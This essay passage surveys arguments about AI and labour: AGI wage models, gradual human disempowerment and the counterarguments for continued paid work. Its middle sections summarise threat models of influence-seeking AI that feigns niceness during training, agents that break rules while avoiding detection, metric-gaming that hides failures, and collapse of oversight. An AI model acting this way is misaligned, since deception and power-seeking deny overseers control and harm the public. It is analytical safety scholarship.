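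Almost all income would then go to the owners of compute. Restrepo mentions two remedies, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. Both rely on the advantages that people have over horses, and neither would happen by itself. Lichtenberg reports that Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, says 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets.

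The transition could be gradual or abrupt, depending on what limits automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, firms automate the least demanding tasks first, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages rise throughout. If the limit is a lack of good algorithms, each breakthrough causes a sudden drop in employment in the affected task. Workers whose last remaining task is automated take a sudden pay cut, while those whose work machines can't yet do earn large temporary premiums.

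### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy, and therefore average wages for a given number of workers, would be at least as high as before. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would make what they made before. A competitive economy already uses its workers where they produce most, so the move could not raise total output. Their work outside the zone must therefore be worth at least as much as their work inside it, and since workers are paid what their work is worth, they must earn at least as much outside it too.

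This is consistent with Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, in which wages collapse, because the two comparisons start from different places. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute and no automation, while Korinek and Suh start from one in which machines already do about 61 per cent of tasks. In the illustration above, the wage was 1 with no automation, rose to more than 2.5, and came back to 1. Workers ended up earning as much as they did at the start, but less than half of what they earned at the peak. People today are somewhere along that curve, so Restrepo's theorem gives them little assurance that their wages won't fall.

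Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) made a similar objection in *Discussion*, their comment on his chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. They accept that going from no automation to complete automation helps workers, but doubt that going from today's partial automation to complete automation would. As some evidence for this doubt, they cite work by Thompson and David Autor which found that wages fall when machines take over the most expert parts of a job, because more people can do what is left and they compete for it.

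The proof also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs, as Restrepo acknowledges. A zone without AGI would have to bid for land, energy and materials against an immensely rich AGI economy. Horses faced a similar problem, since an acre that grew their feed could grow something else. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that even if it didn't, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. But that total could rise while wages fall, if the gains went to people who own land and other scarce inputs.

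Thompson and colleagues note that scarce materials could also undermine growth. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling labour and compute doubles output. If chips or robots need rare earth minerals that computation cannot replace, doubling both will less than double output, and the economy may slow down. This slowdown should not be expected to help workers, since labour lost out in Korinek and Suh's simulation because of the fixed input. The income that does not go to the owners of compute may go to mine owners instead.

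A more hopeful objection is that Restrepo's formula for total output leaves out how demand changes as people get richer. It treats them as wanting more of everything in the same proportions, but Thompson and colleagues note that richer people shift their spending towards things like health care, education and entertainment. They may have enough of some goods and want others, such as a house in the best street, only because few people can have them. Some people also want to work for its own sake, a wish that full automation would frustrate. Labour could keep a larger share than Restrepo allows if spending moves towards services that people value because a person provides them, though landowners would gain instead if it moves towards houses in the best streets.

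Athletes illustrate a problem with Restrepo's definition of AGI. It is hard to see how any amount of compute could replace a runner, because spectators care that a human is running. But Thompson and colleagues don't think this protects labour in general. Growth could continue without limit even if machines did only enough of the work to sustain it, and the economy would look much as Restrepo describes, except that some people would still work as runners. On this point their criticism strengthens his conclusion, because it no longer requires machines that can do everything.

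Their most practical objection is to Restrepo's assumption that compute will keep growing. Thompson and colleagues show that microprocessor performance improved by 52 per cent a year between 1994 and 2003, but by only 4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. The graphics chips that run most AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have done a lot to offset the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. Much of the remaining progress came from spending more money. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, any further increase in computing power would require a proportional increase in spending.

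Automation might then stop well before it reaches Restrepo's end state. Thompson and colleagues say that for many tasks today, AI would cost orders of magnitude more than a person. They cite a 2024 study in which Maja Svanberg and others examined jobs that computer vision could already do, such as visual inspection. Svanberg and her colleagues estimated that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automating it halved every year. That is a strong claim, because annual halving makes something a million times cheaper in two decades. The estimate presumably reflects tasks so small that almost no system would pay for itself. Still, if compute becomes too expensive to expand, the economy could settle into a state where people do some of the bottleneck work, and labour's share would not go to zero.

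Both models also assume that workers are paid their marginal product. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this would hold if wealth became as concentrated as Restrepo predicts. If a few shareholders of AI companies owned nearly everything, they could gain overwhelming political power and use it to change the rules on who gets paid what. Workers might then earn less than the value of the compute they save, and they would need transfers from the state just when the owners of compute had the most influence over the state.

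## How people could lose influence without a machine takeover

Workers whose labour is worth little lose bargaining power as well as pay, because their strikes hurt nobody. In 2025 Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague, David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto and four co-authors extended this point to society as a whole. They argued that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as institutions replace them with AI step by step, a process they called gradual disempowerment. Robert Wiblin, introducing an August 2025 interview with Duvenaud, wrote that people would lose control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

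### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and his co-authors make six claims:

1. Large institutions such as markets and governments broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them serving people. One is deliberate action, such as voting and buying, and the other is the institutions' need for human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
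4. Where institutions already reward behaviour that harms people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Institutions affect each other, so losing control of one makes it harder to control the rest.
6. If they all drift in this way, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The first claim describes many governments too favorably, but the argument only requires that today's institutions treat people better than they would if they didn't need them.

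The argument rests mainly on the distinction between explicit and implicit control. People exert explicit control when they act deliberately to steer an institution, for instance by voting, suing or shopping elsewhere. They have implicit control because the institution is made up of people. A tax office that needs clerks has to treat them tolerably, and it will struggle to carry out an order that most of them find disgusting. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had plenty of weapons but needed people to use them. They wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of its start.

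Explicit control often depends on implicit control. An election changes a government only if officials and soldiers accept the result, and a court order has little effect if nobody will enforce it. Kulveit and his co-authors think people underestimate implicit control because they have never seen a society without it. Every army, firm and church in history has needed people. The explanation is fair, but the lack of such a society also means that evidence for the argument has to come from imperfect comparisons, such as states funded by oil revenue.

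### What ties institutions to people now

Firms need people as workers and as customers. Most households get their money from wages, and firms produce what those households will pay for. If AI does most of the work, more of the money goes to the owners of machines and to other firms, and production shifts towards what they want to buy. A builder may then find data centres more profitable than flats. If labour's share of income fell, even well-paid workers would have less influence over what the economy produces.

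Managers face the most direct pressure to adopt AI, because a firm that keeps people in jobs machines can do will have higher costs and slower decisions than its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that this pressure exists at every level, and that those who cede more control to AI win at the expense of those who cede less. A manager who foresees people losing influence and refuses to take part may just be replaced by someone who will.

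Culture, which includes news, art, religion and morals, depends on people to create it, pass it on and live by it. An idea that ruins its believers' lives tends to lose them eventually. That protection was never strong, as the twentieth century's murderous ideologies showed. It would be weaker still if AI systems wrote most of the songs and news, kept people company, and learned from each other's output, because ideas could then spread without benefiting anyone. A musician who works alone can't match a machine's output, and a website that uses only human writers will have less to offer than its competitors. But readers and listeners can still choose. Kulveit and his co-authors' case is also harder to assess for culture than for the economy, because it is hard to say what it would mean for a culture to serve human interests.

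The state needs people to pay taxes, fight, run its offices and accept its authority. Rulers have often granted rights in return for these things. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police and clerks would have less reason to bargain with its citizens. It would also no longer depend on officials who might leak documents or soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Competition between states creates much of the pressure to automate, since an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

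Wiblin describes how mass unemployment caused by AI could put democracies at a disadvantage. Citizens who can't contribute economically have only activism left, so they campaign for a larger share of what AI produces. A democratic government might then face millions of unemployed people with time to protest, while a government that restricts civil liberties avoids the disruption. Repression may not be an advantage overall, though, because it also makes it harder for a government to learn of its own mistakes.

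### How an insurer might hand over its decisions

Suppose an insurance company employs 400 people to decide claims. In the first year, an AI system drafts every decision and a person approves it. Each review costs £20 in staff time but saves only £6 on average, because one review in 50 catches a mistake and the average mistake would have cost the company £300. In the second year, the company therefore reviews only the largest claims.

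In the third year, rivals that do no reviews settle claims within minutes and cut their premiums. The company starts losing customers and drops all its reviews except for a small random sample. By then customers' AI agents file so many appeals that only another AI system can read them. In the fifth year the head of claims retires, and the board doesn't replace her because little of her department remains.

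In the seventh year the directors learn from a newspaper that the company has been refusing flood claims from elderly customers, who seldom appeal. The refusals are legal and save a lot of money. The directors have the authority to stop them, but the AI system forecasts that doing so would raise premiums by 4 per cent and drive away a tenth of the customers. Nobody at the company knows enough about claims to check the forecast, so the directors ask for a further study, which the same system writes.

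The system has always followed its instructions to settle claims cheaply within the law. If there was a mistake, it was in the second year's calculation, because the £6 did not account for anything the reviewers did beyond catching errors. They would also have noticed a cruel policy, complained about it, perhaps talked to a journalist, and trained their successors.

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a company that gradually hands its advertising over to AI. Human overseers check the AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months or years of finding nothing to correct. The company stops giving detailed instructions and just asks for a new campaign based on past successes. Eventually it gives AI systems access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.

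AI companies face the same choice in their own safety work. In a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra said that the leading companies plan to rely increasingly on AI to make AI safe. Checking everything it does would slow them down, she said, but not checking would give AI the power to take over. She proposes developing methods that would justify relying on its work. The insurer's directors could also use such methods to check whether their system was following instructions, but not whether those instructions were decent.

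### From less influence to possible extinction

A regulator could solve the insurer's problem by requiring every company to have a person review refusals, since no company would then lose customers by doing so. The example therefore assumes that the regulator doesn't act, and Kulveit and his co-authors' fifth claim gives reasons why it might not. The regulator may have replaced its own experts with AI and be unable to judge the industry's forecasts. The government may depend on taxes from the companies it is supposed to restrain. Voters could demand action, but they learn about insurance from news and advice that AI systems produce, some of it on behalf of insurers. The institutions that might correct one another could therefore all depend on AI or on the companies that use it.

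These links can also work in people's favour. In the nineteenth century, public campaigns helped persuade states to pass factory laws that employers disliked. Because people can use their control over one institution to influence others, the fifth claim is strongest if AI weakens their control over all of them at about the same time. A country that automated its firms quickly but its ministries slowly might keep enough capable officials to intervene.

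Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, though they may be richer than ever. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs. Suppose a family's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. The family has lost nearly all its relative economic power but can buy twice as much, as long as prices stay the same. If richer buyers bid up the price of land and electricity tenfold, the family may be unable to pay for food and heating. Relative disempowerment can thus lead to absolute disempowerment when people compete with much richer buyers for things the economy can't make more of.

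This loss of influence could also lead to extinction, even if nobody wants people dead. An economy that no longer depended on human workers or customers could use farmland for solar panels, or pollute the air in ways that don't harm machines. People would object, but they would have no votes, strikes or armies left that could stop it.

This last step needs more support than the earlier ones, because such a rich economy could easily afford to keep people alive. If food and shelter cost $2,000 a person each year, providing them for 8 billion people would cost $16 trillion. That is about 15 per cent of today's world output, but only 0.15 per cent for an economy a hundred times larger. Rising land prices would increase the cost, perhaps greatly. Even so, extinction would require that none of those controlling the resources, whether the remaining human owners or AI systems acting on human instructions,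 chose to spend this much on people.

Kulveit and his co-authors count it as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently loses its influence, and with it most of what it could have achieved, even if it survives, so their main conclusion doesn't require extinction. By that definition, comfortable people with no say in their future, like Butler's well-kept horses, would have suffered a catastrophe.

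### Machines that pursue the wrong thing

Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, described a related scenario six years earlier in *What failure looks like* (2019). It has a slow part and a sudden part. In both, developers fail to solve "intent alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want.

Christiano describes a slow loss of human influence, which he calls "going out with a whimper". He argues that trial and error works well for goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't so easily test whether voting for Alice would help bring about the society Bob wants. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen this bias. Police forces, for example, would first reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime, and later by suppressing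 complaints and hiding their failures. People would notice some of this and choose better measures, but as the system became more complicated, they would need AI to choose the measures too, and that AI would pursue measurable goals of its own.

The police example is persuasive because managers already do this, and a force that needs better figures can discourage victims from reporting. The slow part of the story is therefore close to Kulveit and his co-authors' fourth claim, that AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people did. But the insurer's machines did what the company asked, unlike Christiano's, which fail to do what their users want.

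In Christiano's sudden scenario, AI systems seek influence for themselves. Developers train AI by trying out many versions and keeping those that perform well. A system that wanted influence would also perform well, because that is how it would gain influence. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed nice, they would reward systems for seeming nice, even if they were only pretending. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But developers improve systems gradually, so they may get well-behaved ones before any system is clever enough to pretend.

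Paul Christiano expected influence-seeking systems, if they spread, to be helpful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock left people unable to recover from many systems failing at once. The systems would then have no reason to cooperate. He also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. Some readers took his story to be nonviolent, and a commenter objected that any effective army would by then consist of robots. The sudden collapse is close to a machine takeover, though it begins with people voluntarily handing over control.

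### The selection argument

Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thinks competition could produce dangerous machines even if some developers build safe ones. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI systems meet all three, because companies offer different models, build new ones from old ones or with similar methods, and copy the products that sell.

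The Price equation describes how selection changes a population. If copies inherit a trait exactly, it is:

change in the average trait = covariance between the trait and the number of copies ÷ average number of copies

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Hendrycks gives the example of two kinds of AI agent, one told never to break the law and one that only has to avoid getting caught. The second kind has more options, so it will sometimes do better. If it starts as 1 per cent of all agents and spreads 10 per cent faster in each round of copying, it makes up 54 per cent after 50 rounds and 99 per cent after 100. A small advantage is therefore enough for it to become the majority, and AI developers can produce new versions much faster than animals breed.

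Selection would also favour honesty if customers preferred honest agents. People have selected dogs for thousands of years, and dogs are on the whole friendly to them. Hendrycks therefore has to show that the market will favour bad traits over good ones. He argues that customers can't always tell a useful system from one that only appears useful, and that a system its owner can easily switch off is less likely to survive than one built into daily operations. These are good reasons to expect some bad traits to spread, but they don't show that such traits would prevail in general, because a company that catches its agent lying or stealing will probably replace it.

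His historical evidence is about transparency. In 1997 engineers could inspect the rules by which IBM's Deep Blue chose its chess moves. The systems that later replaced such programs learn for themselves, and even their makers don't fully understand them. This is fair evidence that buyers will give up transparency for performance, but weak evidence that they will accept disloyal machines.

The argument also uses the word "selfish" very broadly. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at others' expense, whatever its intentions, so an AI system that takes over someone's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts systems that help people build more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand. Selection will very likely favour AI that is selfish in this sense, but the market also favoured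 tractors, which were selfish in the same sense. The frightening conclusion is about machines that deceive people and seek power, and it depends on the further claim that deceit helps them compete. Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent the competition on which the whole argument depends.

### The obsolescence regime

Cotra calls the end point of this delegation the "obsolescence regime", in which people would prefer to give almost any task to AI rather than to another person, and firms or countries that relied on human decisions could not keep up. In *What we're doing here*, the opening post of her blog Planned Obsolescence, she describes the blog's subject as a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. A society could enter this regime even if its machines were perfectly loyal, but if they turned out not to be, it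 would be at their mercy.

In April 2023 the journalist Kelsey Piper argued on the same blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the most important thing is to pause before training a model able "to obsolete humans entirely". That rule would be sensible if a single model caused people to lose influence. It would have done little for the insurer, which lost control through a series of small decisions and could have done so with several ordinary models.

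The arguments differ in whether they need misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what its users intend, and in how much they rely on competition:

| Argument | Does it need misaligned AI? | Does it need competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and co-authors) | No | Not always, but competition punishes those who keep people in charge |
| *What failure looks like*, slow part | Yes, AI pursues measurable goals instead of what people want | No, but competition makes it costly to stop |
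| *What failure looks like*, sudden part | Yes, some systems seek influence | No, training alone could produce such systems |
| Selection (Hendrycks) | Not at the start, since selection produces it | Yes |
| Obsolescence regime (Cotra) | No, but misalignment makes the regime far more dangerous | Yes |

Of these, only gradual disempowerment could in principle happen with neither. A government without rivals might still replace its clerks because machines cost less, and citizens might welcome the shorter queues.

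### Where gradual disempowerment could fail

The argument fails if institutions serve people mainly because of laws, votes and moral habits that would survive automation. Kulveit and his co-authors have to show that these protections depend on institutions needing people. The Moscow coup supports that claim, since no law stopped the plotters. Welfare for severely disabled people is evidence against it, because many states pay for it and get little work or tax in return. But those states answer to voters who work and may one day need such help themselves.

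The argument also assumes that competition is strong enough to disadvantage those who don't replace people with AI. This is often untrue within a country. Rich countries forbid child labour, and some still use juries in murder trials, though a panel of judges might be quicker. The assumption is more plausible between countries, because no government can impose a rule on all of them.

It is harder to say whether obedient AI would help people keep control. An honest AI adviser as capable as the systems that companies use could have told the insurer's directors in the second year what they were about to lose. Advice alone would not have changed their incentives, since the company would still have lost customers to cheaper rivals. But good advisers might also help companies, voters and governments agree on common rules and notice when someone breaks them. People who expect loyal AI to be enough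 tend to believe it would make such agreements much easier. Kulveit and his co-authors doubt this, so they want research and policy that protect human influence directly.

Finally, the argument requires that people be unable to reverse the change once they regret it. On the podcast AXRP in December 2021, Christiano said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, almost everyone doing anything in the world will be an AI that doesn't want to go back, and together these AIs could prevent it. This assumes that the machines have aims of their own. Obedient machines would not resist, so in Kulveit and his co-authors' version the obstacles have to come from people who profit from the machines, from rival countries, and from the loss of the skills needed to work without AI.

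## Economic arguments that people will still have paid work

Economists have three main reasons for expecting people to keep paid work even if machines outperform them at everything people do today. People may still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, new kinds of work may replace the old ones, and customers may want some things only from another person. How much the work would pay also matters, since badly paid workers have little bargaining power.

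### Comparative advantage

The economist Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day do every task better than people, but he argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. He makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he published on his blog Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted with clarifications in 2026. His example is a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary. Marc employs the secretary anyway, because time he spends typing is time he can't spend making deals. The secretary gives up much less by typing, so he has a lower opportunity cost and therefore a comparative advantage in typing, even though Marc is better at it. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, even a person who is worse than a machine at every task.

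Suppose a machine can earn $1,000 an hour doing research, or can do in one hour care work that takes a human five hours. Its owner will rent it out for care only at $1,000 an hour or more, which is $200 for each hour of human work it replaces. A human carer who charges less than $200 an hour costs less than the machine, even though she is slower. If her next-best job pays $20 an hour, she will earn between $20 and $200 an hour as a carer, depending on how many other people want to be carers.

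Now suppose companies build so many machines that the most valuable research is already under way, and another machine-hour of research earns only $10. A machine's owner will then rent it out for care at $10 an hour. The most a carer can charge falls to $2 an hour, a hundredth of what it was, even though she still has a comparative advantage in care.

The argument therefore implies good pay only if machine time stays scarce relative to its valuable uses. Smith grants this in the Noahpinion repost, where he says he claimed only that plentiful, well-paid work was possible. One reason to expect it, he says, would be a limit that applies to the total amount of AI but not to people. He suggests two such limits, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. He now thinks the economic danger is that AI will take the land and energy people need to live,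 and he favours laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

Relying on a limit on compute is a large concession, because trade theory guarantees everyone a comparative advantage but doesn't guarantee that compute will be limited. Physical limits are unlikely to stop its growth soon, since the estimates that Restrepo cites leave room for the world's computing capacity to grow by a factor of 10³³. The cost of chips and power might limit it for a while. A legal limit would have to hold despite the competition between companies and between states that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, because whoever ignored it would have more machines.

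Compute has recently become more valuable. In a June 2026 debate with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, an Nvidia chip used for AI, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although newer chips are much better and the world has far more of them. He attributed this to more capable models, which make each chip's time worth more. Over the longer term, compute had been losing value. Under Moore's law, chips double in power about every 18 months. One of the economists, Philip Trammell of Epoch AI, offered a pessimistic version in which the value of computation halves every 18 months. At that rate, the ceiling on the carer's pay would fall from $200 to $2 in ten years.

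A carer who earns $2 an hour might still be able to buy a lot. If machine time costs only $10 an hour, the food and clothes that machines produce will be cheap too, and an hour of her work will still be worth 12 minutes of machine time. But rent and heating might not be cheap, because data centres also need land and power. Competition for land could also raise the price of food. If the land that grows one person's food could earn $20 a day as a site for solar panels, her food would cost at least $20 a day, which is more than the $16 she earns in eight hours.

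Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AGI could push wages below the minimum a person needs to stay alive. He accepts that two centuries of automation raised average wages, but expects that AGI may break the pattern because earlier machines could not replace workers at every task. In his view, comparative advantage does not rule this out, because it implies that a person's work will be worth something but does not guarantee that the pay will cover food.

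Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that wages could collapse while most people became far better off, because people also have income from other sources, such as investments. But many people own too little to live on investments. All three authors work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, so they have an interest in an optimistic conclusion.

In reply to the argument, Restrepo points to the work of David Ricardo, the English economist who made comparative advantage famous and used it to explain trade between countries. Restrepo says Ricardo's example with two countries and two goods implies only that at least one country will specialise. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine the prices. Restrepo therefore considers it a misreading of Ricardo to expect people to do all the care and machines all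 the research.

If compute keeps growing, machines will set the price of work, much as a large country sets prices when it trades with a small one. Suppose clients want 100 million hours of care and people can supply only 10 million, so machines supply the other 90 million. Every human worker could be a carer, as comparative advantage predicts, but clients would pay them no more than the machines' owners charge for the same care. Supplementary work is the exception, because people might do all of it, though at capped wages.

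It is unclear how soon any of this would matter. Two economists discussed Restrepo's paper in the newsletter Empiricrafting. One thought we can infer little about the next hundred years from limits reached in the very long run. The other put the chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI than today at 71 per cent, up from 70 before considering the paper.

The carer example leaves out some of the costs of employing people. Patel suggested in the debate that AI systems could work thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow, so adding a person would slow everything down. If a machine that earns $1,000 an hour has to wait ten minutes for a person's answer, the wait costs about $167 on top of that person's pay. Trammell agreed, and compared this with O-ring production, which economists named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space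 shuttle Challenger. In this kind of production, one bad component can ruin the whole product, so a firm may avoid using AI for nine-tenths of a job if the AI does it slightly worse than a person. Once machines are more reliable than people, the firm has the same reason not to use a person for the last tenth. This threatens a carer less than an engineer, because most of a carer's work is with the client.

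### New kinds of work

Ricardo was also an early pessimist about machines, as Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, recounted in the Patel debate. Ricardo first expected the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to benefit everyone by lowering prices, then decided it would put people out of work. Machines did take over the jobs he had in mind, but customers spent the money they saved on other things, which created new jobs. Albrecht expects something similar to happen with AI.

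In a 2018 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo modelled this history as a race between automation, which takes tasks away from workers, and the invention of new tasks for them to do. In their model, automation that makes labour cheaper also makes it more profitable to find new uses for labour, which partly protects workers. But they assume that people start with an advantage over machines in the new tasks.

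David Autor attributes the value of new work to expertise. A new technology creates a need for skills that few people have, and those few can charge for them. Air traffic control, for example, became a paid job only after aeroplanes were invented. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) extends this to existing jobs, where the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks. The remaining tasks needed more skill, so wages rose and fewer people qualified. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, which opened the job to more people at lower pay. Autor and Thompson also consider a future in which human expertise has no economic value, so their framework does not guarantee that paid work will survive.

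The best-known evidence for new work is an estimate that about six in ten workers in the United States have jobs that did not exist in 1940. Autor and colleagues made the estimate by counting job titles. Smith's examples of new titles are digital media marketing and dance therapist. He adds that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, so the new work didn't come with lower pay.

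Job titles are an imperfect measure of new work, though. A dance therapist dances, watches and listens, all of which people already did in 1940. If most new jobs recombine old tasks, as Korinek and Suh argue, machines may be able to do a new job as soon as it is created.

The figure for 1940 can show how much depends on this. Six jobs in ten over about 80 years is roughly 0.75 per cent of employment a year. Suppose new work keeps appearing at that rate and machines eventually learn all of it. If they need 40 years to catch up with each new job, then at any time about 30 per cent of work is new work that only people can do:

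0.75 per cent a year × 40 years = 30 per cent

If machines need only five years, the share is less than 4 per cent. The history since 1940 is good evidence that people will keep inventing work, but much weaker evidence about how long only people will be able to do it, because no earlier machine had a general ability to learn new jobs.

Existing jobs can also grow when machines take over part of them. Suppose AI cuts the human hours needed to write a program by nine-tenths. Programmers would work as many hours as before if lower prices led customers to order ten times as many programs, but 70 per cent fewer if customers ordered only three times as many. Demand for software seems to respond strongly to price, while demand for food does not. Imas told Patel that economists lack good data on this for most products, though many forecasts about jobs depend on it.

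The politics newsletter Slow Boring complained that economists put too much weight on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution began. Korinek's account of land and labour suggests that for most of history before then, a typical worker's wage stayed close to subsistence. The evidence that new work raises wages comes entirely from a period when labour was the scarce input.

Korinek, Autor and Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab at Yale discussed these questions in *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, which the Wall Street Journal published on 28 June 2026. Autor said that technology automates and complements work but also "creates new expertise and new work", according to MIT News. He did not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value". Korinek models something close to that world in his AGI scenarios, where wages fall to what a machine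 earns. The two economists differ mainly on whether machines could have judgement and empathy, a question economics can't answer.

Gimbel is more concerned with the years in between. In the *Oman Observer*'s *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she says the pressing question about the coming shock is "how painful is it going to be?" The answer depends on speed. Tawil, in an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that the whole debate about AI and jobs depends on when AI will do many tasks reliably and how strong and fast job creation will be.

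Autor has studied a case in which job creation was too slow. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the United States lost about 4 million manufacturing jobs in about seven years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, partly because of Chinese competition. That was only about 2.5 per cent of American jobs, but the losses were concentrated in particular industries and towns, where workers could find no comparable work. Many moved to much lower-paid service jobs or stopped working. Autor thinks a labour market can absorb a change of ten percentage points over ten years, but not overnight, and he doubts that money can compensate people for the loss of status and purpose.

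Slow change can hurt workers too. American telephone exchanges replaced their operators gradually between 1920 and 1940, and Imas says the operators found other work, but at lower pay. New jobs also don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. A study of the postwar United States, which MIT News also reports, found that technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers.

Economists who have thought most about new tasks are not confident that there will be enough of them. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a Wall Street Journal panel of economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Eight expected no net change in jobs, five a net loss and two a net gain. The five included Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose model made new tasks central to the subject.

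### Goods that people want from other people

Customers may keep paying people for work that a machine could do equally well. Some goods are human-intrinsic, meaning that people value them partly because a person provides them, as with a live concert or a visit from a priest. Imas calls the part of the economy that sells these goods the relational sector.

In the Patel debate, Imas described a medical service in which machines do everything except deliver the diagnosis and offer support. If patients will pay more for a doctor to do that part, doctors will still have paid work. Restrepo, who thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from an excellent AI doctor because it wasn't human. Very few would, but they might also want a human doctor to explain the AI's diagnosis to them.

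Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows that even a mild preference for human work could keep labour's share of income high. He supposes that people get satisfaction, or utility, from two things, the goods that machines produce (*K*) and the services that people provide (*L*):

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^−*K*) + (1 − *e*^−*L*)

Here *e* is about 2.718. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of utility and human services at most 1, so people in this example could live very well without any human services. The price of each good is proportional to its marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from one more unit. Marginal utility is 10*e*^−*K* for machine goods and *e*^−*L* for human services. Spending on each is its quantity times its price.

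There are only so many people, so let *L* stay at 1 while machines produce more and more:

| Machine output (*K*) | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human services | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

In one example, doubling machine output from 5 to 10 units cuts the marginal utility of machine goods (the value of one more unit) by more than 99%. People then want little more of what machines make, so they spend almost all their money on one another's work. Trammell notes that spending shifts toward human work whenever doubling the quantity of machine goods cuts their marginal utility by more than half. If doubling cuts it by exactly half, spending on machine goods stays the same as their quantity grows.

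In *What will be scarce?* (2026), Imas looks for evidence that people change what they buy as they get richer. His main historical example is farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Food became cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and that the gap is even larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

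Imas and Graelin Mandel also ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a print made by a person 44 per cent more when they learned it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For a print made by AI, the increase was 21 per cent. Imas concludes that people see anything AI makes as easy to reproduce. In the debate with Patel, he said that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which doesn't fit the 21 per cent increase.

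The experiment is good evidence about art, but art is a favourable case for the argument because the buyers paid partly to have something that other people could not have. Parents don't choose a nursery teacher for that reason, and would probably be glad if every child had one as good. Imas thinks the argument extends to teachers, nurses, therapists and hotel staff, whose attention and warmth are part of what customers buy. These and similar sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. But no machine can yet do the whole of most of these jobs, so the number doesn't show how many customers would pay extra for a person if a machine could do the same work. Imas says that nobody has collected the data that would settle this, by asking customers what they would pay for the same service with and without a human in each part of it.

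His Starbucks example has a similar weakness. The coffee chain automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. This shows that customers noticed the difference in a café today, when cheap machine-made coffee is available almost anywhere. But Starbucks is only one company, and its managers could change their minds again.

Trammell doubts that human-intrinsic goods will keep labour's share high in the long run, despite his own example. His first reason is that machines will make new kinds of goods, not just more of the same ones. In the Patel debate, he imagined an economist in Mongolia long ago who knows of horses, yoghurt and yurts and tries to predict life with far better machines. The economist might expect people to have all the horses and yoghurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many more things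 to buy, and the share they spend on singers is still negligible.

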